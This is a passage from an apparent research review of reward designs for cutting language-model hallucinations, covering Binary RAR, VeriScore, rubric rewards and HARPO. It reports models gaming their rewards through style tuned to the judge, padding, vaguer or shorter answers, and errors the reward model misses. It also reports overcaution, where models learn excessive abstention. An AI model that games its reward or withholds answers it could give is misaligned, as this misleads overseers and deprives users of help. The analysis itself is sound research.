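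This caution depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if necessary. When the test prompt omitted that instruction, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions.

For long answers, the model earns 1 if a judge finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for lack of detail and 0.2 for formatting errors. This avoids dilution, because no number of true claims can make up for a false one. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of supported claims and found it slightly better for claim accuracy, with little benefit for whole answers.

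The penalty for lack of detail is too weak to prevent shorter answers. A bare but fully correct answer gets a reward of 0.8, and a detailed one gets 1. Adding detail increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of any error by less than 20 percentage points. The table shows claims per answer before and after training, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracy.

| Model and test | True claims | False claims |
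|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| MiMo 7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo 7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

Qwen's biographies clearly improved. But on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, it lost three true claims for every false one it removed. Its answers there were already about 90% accurate, so more of the claims it could lose were true.

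Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. One rewarded an answer when a judge rated it more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, probably because the judge marked down the longer original answers for their errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer but had the lowest accuracy of the three methods on every long-answer test.

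The tests used two small models and only 100 prompts each for biographies and LongFact. A model other than the training judge checked those answers using web search, which makes it less likely that the gains came from exploiting the judge. However, the whole-answer results count declining to answer as fully correct, and Qwen declined about 30% of the biography prompts.

Counting claims doesn't show whether an answer includes the facts that matter. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares answers with a checklist prepared before training and rewards them for both accuracy and coverage of the checklist. Because this needs no web searches during training, computing the reward took 57 seconds in the paper's timing test, compared with 235 seconds for VeriScore, when both ran one step at a time. Preparing the checklists and reward models took 20 hours. Short answers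 lose points for the items they omit, and padding doesn't raise the coverage score, but the checklist has to contain the right facts.

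## All-or-nothing rewards and the cost to general capability

Training that makes a model state fewer falsehoods can cost it four different things, and a single score easily confuses them.

| Loss | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | Accuracy falls even when the prompt forbids "I don't know" |
| Correct answers that the model now withholds | Correct answers fall when the model may decline, but return when it has to answer |
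| Useful detail | Answers contain fewer true claims, or miss points that the user needed |
| Unrelated skills | Scores fall on mathematics, coding or instruction following |

The difference matters because a developer can recover withheld answers by changing the prompt, while restoring lost knowledge takes more training. For example, after training with Gao and colleagues' ternary reward, Llama got right about 74% of the BBH reasoning questions it attempted, even though its lower overall score looked like a loss of reasoning skill.

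In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues tried to avoid all four losses with a simple reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). An answer gets a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and retrieved documents. A single contradiction makes the reward 0, however many true claims the answer contains.

### Checking for contradictions

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 selected prompts that call for checkable facts. For each one, Chen and colleagues searched the web using the answer already in the collection, saved up to ten pages, and dropped the prompt if they found fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages most relevant to each new answer, and Qwen3-32B judges the whole answer against them. Because the system doesn't check claims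 one by one, it processes answers two to four times as fast as one using VeriScore.

The verifier is instructed not to treat omissions, or information that the documents don't mention, as errors. A true claim therefore doesn't lose the reward just because the search missed the right page. But an invented claim also passes if no retrieved passage contradicts it, so an extrinsic hallucination such as a description of a nonexistent bookshop's stock could earn a reward of 1. Dropping prompts with few pages makes this less likely in training, but the model then practises mainly on well-documented subjects.

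This leniency probably helps the method work. About three-quarters of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were false before training, so a perfect verifier would give nearly every biography a reward of 0 and leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. If the verifier instead found a contradiction in only 5% of claims, a 30-claim answer would pass 21% of the time, and about 86% of groups of eight answers would contain both passes and failures.

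### Results on Qwen3

Chen and colleagues trained two reasoning models that had already been fully post-trained, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They measured false claims in biographies and in answers about other, often obscure, subjects (WildHallucinations). For short answers, they used PopQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and told the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. For general requests, they used AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4.1 rates a model's answer above a reference model's, with a correction for length. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

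| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, quality rated by a model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

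Binary RAR reduced false claims the most and left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged. For long answers, its lead over VeriScore came almost entirely from biographies. On WildHallucinations the two were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The gap was much wider for short answers, especially on the smaller model, which got 41.9% wrong with Binary RAR and 62.2% with VeriScore.

The VeriScore model mainly lost useful detail. Two tests of open-ended chat, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, account for more than four-fifths of the drop in its average score. It lost less than two points on every reasoning, mathematics and coding test, so Binary RAR's advantage on those tests is small. The VeriScore reward also seems to have used only the share of claims that were supported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that adding a term for relevance largely restored judges' preference for the answers, so a model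 trained with a graded reward could probably score above 42.2.

The ten-test average is also too noisy to show that Binary RAR improves other skills. BBH scores rose by 4.0 points on the larger model but fell by 2.4 on the smaller one, whose ten-test average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 2.0 and 1.4 points on the two models, which could reflect a small but real decline in that skill.

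### Correct answers withheld

The published error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions are enough to calculate the tradeoff on short answers. Figures in italics are calculated.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when it has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | *20.4%* | 71.2% | *8.4%* | 20.2% |
| PopQA, after | *18.0%* | 26.8% | 55.2% | 20.6% |
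| GPQA, before | *48.8%* | 50.0% | *1.2%* | 48.2% |
| GPQA, after | *44.2%* | 28.3% | 27.5% | 48.8% |

The model abstained very selectively on PopQA, losing about one correct answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. Its accuracy held steady when it had to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge. If forcing the model to answer every question doesn't change the answers it would have given by choice, it would have got only about 5% of the declined questions right, compared with 40% of those it chose to answer.

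The trade was less favourable on GPQA, where the model lost about one correct answer for every five wrong ones it avoided, partly because a guess among a few options is often right. It is still worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of a point. On PopQA, a penalty of a twentieth of a point is enough.

The preprint's abstract describes these changes as "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but the figures are percentage points. Relative to the starting error rates, the reductions are 62% and 43%. In the ICML 2026 version's abstract, Chen and colleagues give the results for Qwen3-8B both as relative reductions, 39.3% for long answers and 54.4% for short ones.

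### Why the model keeps answering

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, because it contradicts no document. If a GRPO group contains two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct answers and abstentions each get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers get −1. A ternary reward discourages abstention in groups where correct answers outnumber wrong ones, but Binary RAR never does. Under Binary RAR, answering has a lower expected reward than abstaining unless the model is certain to be right, in which case the two are equal.

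Only the KL penalty favours answering. The training objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy. At its maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another does not increase the objective, so $r(y)-\beta\ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ is the same for every answer. The best policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

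Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 65% of the time, and abstains 5% of the time. With $\beta=0.001$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is so large that wrong answers practically disappear. Correct answers and abstentions keep their starting odds of 30 to 5, so the model answers correctly $30/35$, or about 86%, of the time and abstains the other 14%.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average reward | Divergence | Objective |
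|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 65% | 5% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.350 |
| Optimum | 86% | 0% | 14% | 1 | 1.05 | 0.999 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 3.00 | 0.997 |

Always abstaining scores only 0.002 below the optimum. The optimum depends heavily on the starting model's behavior. If that model had abstained 40% of the time and been wrong 30% of the time, the optimum would be 43% correct answers and 57% abstentions. A model that never abstained would not learn to abstain from this reward. Binary RAR suits models like Qwen3 because they have already learned to express uncertainty but rarely do.

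A developer could make the reward itself favour answering by giving correct answers a slightly higher reward. If a correct answer received $1+b$, answering would have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeded $1/(1+b)$, so $b=1/3$ would set a threshold of 75%. This is harder with open-ended prompts, because the verifier would have to confirm that an answer is correct, not just find no contradiction.

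### Questions outside the training set

Chen and colleagues report a proof that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. The optimum above has this property, but it assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer to each question separately. In the example, correct answers rise from 30% to 86% because the verifier's verdicts identify the right answer. A question that wasn't used in training has no verdicts to identify the correct answer, so the probability taken from wrong answers can't all go to it.

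A habit of abstaining when unsure can carry over. On PopQA, abstentions rose by 47 percentage points, correct answers fell slightly, and accuracy hardly changed when the model was forced to answer. Training had taught the model when to decline, but there was no sign that it had taught it any of the facts tested.

Taken to its limit, this habit would make the model far too cautious. Suppose training can change only how often the model answers, and the model is right with probability $q$ when it does. If it started by abstaining on a share $a_0$ of such questions, the optimal odds of answering against abstaining are

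$$\frac{1-a_0}{a_0}\,e^{-(1-q)/\beta}.$$

With $a_0=5\%$ and $\beta=0.003$, a model that is 99% likely to be right would answer only 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.001$, it would answer fewer than one such question in a thousand. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B still answered 45% of PopQA questions, and only 40% of those answers were right. Training must therefore have stopped long before this limit. The proof doesn't guarantee the good balance on PopQA, which depends on how long the run lasted and how the habit generalised.

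Chen and colleagues' simpler explanation is that the easiest way for the model to earn the reward without changing much is to keep its confident answers and express uncertainty about the rest. This describes the behaviour they observed, but it doesn't establish how confident the model must be to keep an answer. The required confidence would probably rise with longer training, and results with the ternary reward show that a model can end up always abstaining.

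### Shorter answers

The same reasoning applies to claims within a long answer. Adding a claim can't raise a Binary RAR reward. If the claim has a 90% chance of passing, it multiplies the whole answer's chance of earning 1 by at most 0.9. Under this reward alone, the best response to any request is therefore short, vague or empty, and again only the KL penalty keeps the model from responding that way. A graded score, by contrast, rewards adding a claim that is more reliable than the rest of the answer.

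At the right setting, the penalty seems to work well. Qwen3-8B's average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims fell from about 21 to 5. The published hallucination rate for biographies after training is 45.8%, which is higher than these totals imply, presumably because it averages the rate for each answer. Without AlpacaEval's correction for length, the shorter answers won 59.3% of comparisons, compared with 59.4% before training.

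Chen and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient $\beta$ and found that with 0.001 the model wrote overly short, uninformative answers and lost AlpacaEval comparisons, while 0.003 prevented this. Even these small coefficients can matter for long answers. If a much shorter style had a divergence of 50, the penalty would be 0.05 with $\beta = 0.001$ and 0.15 with $\beta = 0.003$.

This result contradicts the plain-language summary of the conference paper, in which Chen and colleagues write that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". It also casts doubt on the stated training settings. The preprint gives $\beta$ as 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model. If the experiment on $\beta$ used the 8B model, the setting given for the main result is the one that failed. The two values may have been swapped, and anyone repeating the work should check them against the final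 paper.

Chen and colleagues also changed the reward itself, to find out which part of the design protects answer quality:

- **A pass mark for VeriScore.** An answer earned 1 if its VeriScore was at least 0.5. The model still exploited the scorer's sensitivity to style, and answer quality fell.
- **The share of claims without a contradiction.** This forgave failed searches, as Binary RAR does, but the model added correct statements with little relevance to the question.
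- **A factuality rating from 0 to 10.** The verifier was the same as for Binary RAR, but the model learned to write in styles that it rated highly.

Grading the whole answer with a single verdict, and giving no credit for partial success, worked. A binary score alone is not enough, and neither is a search for contradictions. With a single verdict, a model no longer gains reward by padding its answer, but it can still gain by saying less.

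Rewarding general quality doesn't solve the problem either. In one example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 points on a 10-point scale. Training on such scores increased the rate of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

### Choosing when to stop

The evidence that Binary RAR preserves general capability partly reflects how Chen and colleagues chose the models. They stopped training when a checkpoint fell by more than 10% on any of the capability tests, then reported results on those same tests. This rule is sensible for a developer, but it made large losses unlikely to appear in the table. Tests not used to decide when to stop would provide better evidence.

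The comparison between methods has a similar problem. The VeriScore model lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, far beyond the limit, even though Chen and colleagues stopped training it after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to prevent such damage. They may have reported the checkpoint that triggered the rule, or applied the rule less strictly. An earlier VeriScore checkpoint might have kept more quality but reduced false claims less. Plotting hallucination against quality at every checkpoint of each training run would show which reward gives the better tradeoff.

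The KL penalty protects unrelated skills only indirectly. *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, a paper on forgetting in reasoning models, points out that the penalty applies only to the task being trained. If every prompt asks for facts, nothing directly stops the model's coding answers from changing. The paper proposes replay, which mixes other tasks into training and gives more weight to those that are lagging or unstable. Chen and colleagues preserved mathematics and coding over a short training run without replay, perhaps because their prompts had little in common with those skills.

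The preprint covers only Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In the conference abstract, Chen and colleagues say they evaluated "multiple widely used models", but the abstract gives figures only for Qwen3-8B. Models of this size get most PopQA questions wrong, so training can remove many errors without losing many correct answers. The tradeoff could be different for a model that already answers most questions correctly.

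### Rewards for covering the question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much greater harm from an all-or-nothing reward in *From Refuse to Richness*. Their reward is stricter than Binary RAR because an answer earns 1 only if a judge finds support for every sentence, either in a supplied document or in world knowledge. In early runs on one model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the final system gives a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge.

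Their remedy is a rubric for each question, listing the points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list, and a third model merged the two. Covering the required points earns up to 0.8, in proportion to how many the answer covers, and optional points earn the remaining 0.2 once the required ones are complete. The full reward is

$$r=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,R,$$

where $G$ is 1 if every sentence has support, $C$ is the rubric score, and $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. An answer with one unsupported sentence loses half a point but still gets credit for its content.

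The table compares this reward with others on 4,000 training prompts, half with documents and half without. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-4B and the second is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. CL-bench is a test scored with checklists. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed competitor's.

| Reward | Answers fully supported | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
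|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% / 21% | 46% / 36% | 16.0 / 19.4 | 12.6% / 6.4% | 20.8% / 4.6% |
| Support only | 41% / 51% | 33% / 16% | 11.7 / 8.6 | 9.0% / 1.7% | 10.8% / 1.6% |
| Support, number of claims and preference | 31% / 50% | 42% / 22% | 19.9 / 8.9 | 13.1% / 2.5% | 20.6% / 2.4% |
| Support and rubric | 26% / 50% | 48% / 46% | 23.0 / 17.3 | 13.5% / 7.5% | 18.0% / 2.8% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 27% / 38% | 50% / 46% | 24.9 / 17.8 | 13.6% / 9.5% | 29.2% / 5.8% |
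| Rubric only | 10% / 15% | 55% / 53% | 36.0 / 34.5 | 15.9% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 5.6% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers but halved its success at creative writing, which wasn't part of the training. Rewarding the rubric alone had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues prefer the three-part reward because it was the only one that improved both models on support, CL-bench and creative writing. For factual questions, the Llama results are a good reason to leave out the preference term. With support and rubric only, half the answers were fully supported, compared with 38% under the three-part reward, and coverage was the same.

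The coverage figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the rubric rewards, because the training and test rubrics came from the same process. They also seem to count points in answers that contain errors. Wang and colleagues say that their main coverage figure gives credit only to fully supported answers, but they report 55% coverage for the rubric-only model, and only 10% of its answers are fully supported. If the other answers received no credit, its coverage could be at most 10%.

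Credit for flawed answers weakens the incentive to be accurate when errors are common. Suppose a question has ten required points, so covering one more adds $0.4\times0.08=0.032$ to the reward. If the answer so far has a 30% chance of being fully supported, adding a sentence that covers another point raises the expected reward only if that sentence has more than about a 79% chance of being supported. If the answer has only a 5% chance, $G$ contributes at most 0.025 on average, so adding the sentence raises the expected reward even if the sentence is certain to be false, as long as the judge counts the point as covered.

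This is a serious limitation for answers from memory. Almost none of the biographies that the models wrote without documents were fully supported under any of the rewards. The improvements in the table therefore come from other tests, some of which supply the source text. They provide little evidence about extrinsic hallucination on obscure subjects, where a model might learn more from a reward that distinguishes five false claims from twenty than from one that gives both answers zero.

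It isn't clear why Binary RAR preserved answer quality on Qwen3-4B while a similar reward damaged it in Wang and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues used a stricter test of support, which penalizes any true claim that the judge can't confirm. Chen and colleagues also stopped training at the first large loss of quality. The two groups measured different things as well: a model can make as many true claims as before and still omit the ones that a rubric requires.

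### Creative writing

Creative writing is a useful test of overcaution because the user wants the model to invent things. A made-up village in a story isn't a hallucination, since the story doesn't present it as true. But a model trained only to avoid unsupported statements may write duller fiction, as the support-only results suggest.

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2026) trains for both goals at once. It concerns fidelity to supplied documents, so it bears on extrinsic hallucination only indirectly. A reward model based on Qwen3-4B marks the parts of an answer that the source doesn't support. If it marks nothing, the answer gets 1 plus a reward for writing quality, judged against a reference answer. Otherwise the reward is minus the share of text marked, so an answer with 5% marked gets −0.05 and one with 20% marked gets −0.20. GRPO can therefore still learn from a group in which every answer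 contains an error, which it can't do with Binary RAR.

The share of creative prompts in the training mixture also falls from 95% at the start to 5% at the end, so training always includes some. On Qwen3-4B, the method cut the share of answers with hallucinations from 3.29% to 1.02% on MultiHopRAG, a question-answering test with documents. The creative-writing score rose from 17.0% to 27.5%.

HARPO gives its writing reward only when an all-or-nothing condition is met, and the model's creative-writing score still rose, although Wang and colleagues argue that such conditions suppress creative writing. This is probably because HARPO trains on creative prompts and rewards good writing, while Wang and colleagues used creative writing only as a test. The condition itself may contribute little to the gain. When Yu and colleagues instead added the two rewards with fixed weights, the model had a higher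 creative-writing score and a slightly lower hallucination rate on MultiHopRAG, though it hallucinated more in summaries.

The hallucination rates come from the same reward model that was used to train the system, and each experiment ran only once. On human-labelled data, that reward model missed 39% of the summaries and 35% of the question-answering responses that contained hallucinations. The trained model could have learned to make the kinds of errors that the reward model misses, and the reported rates would still have fallen.
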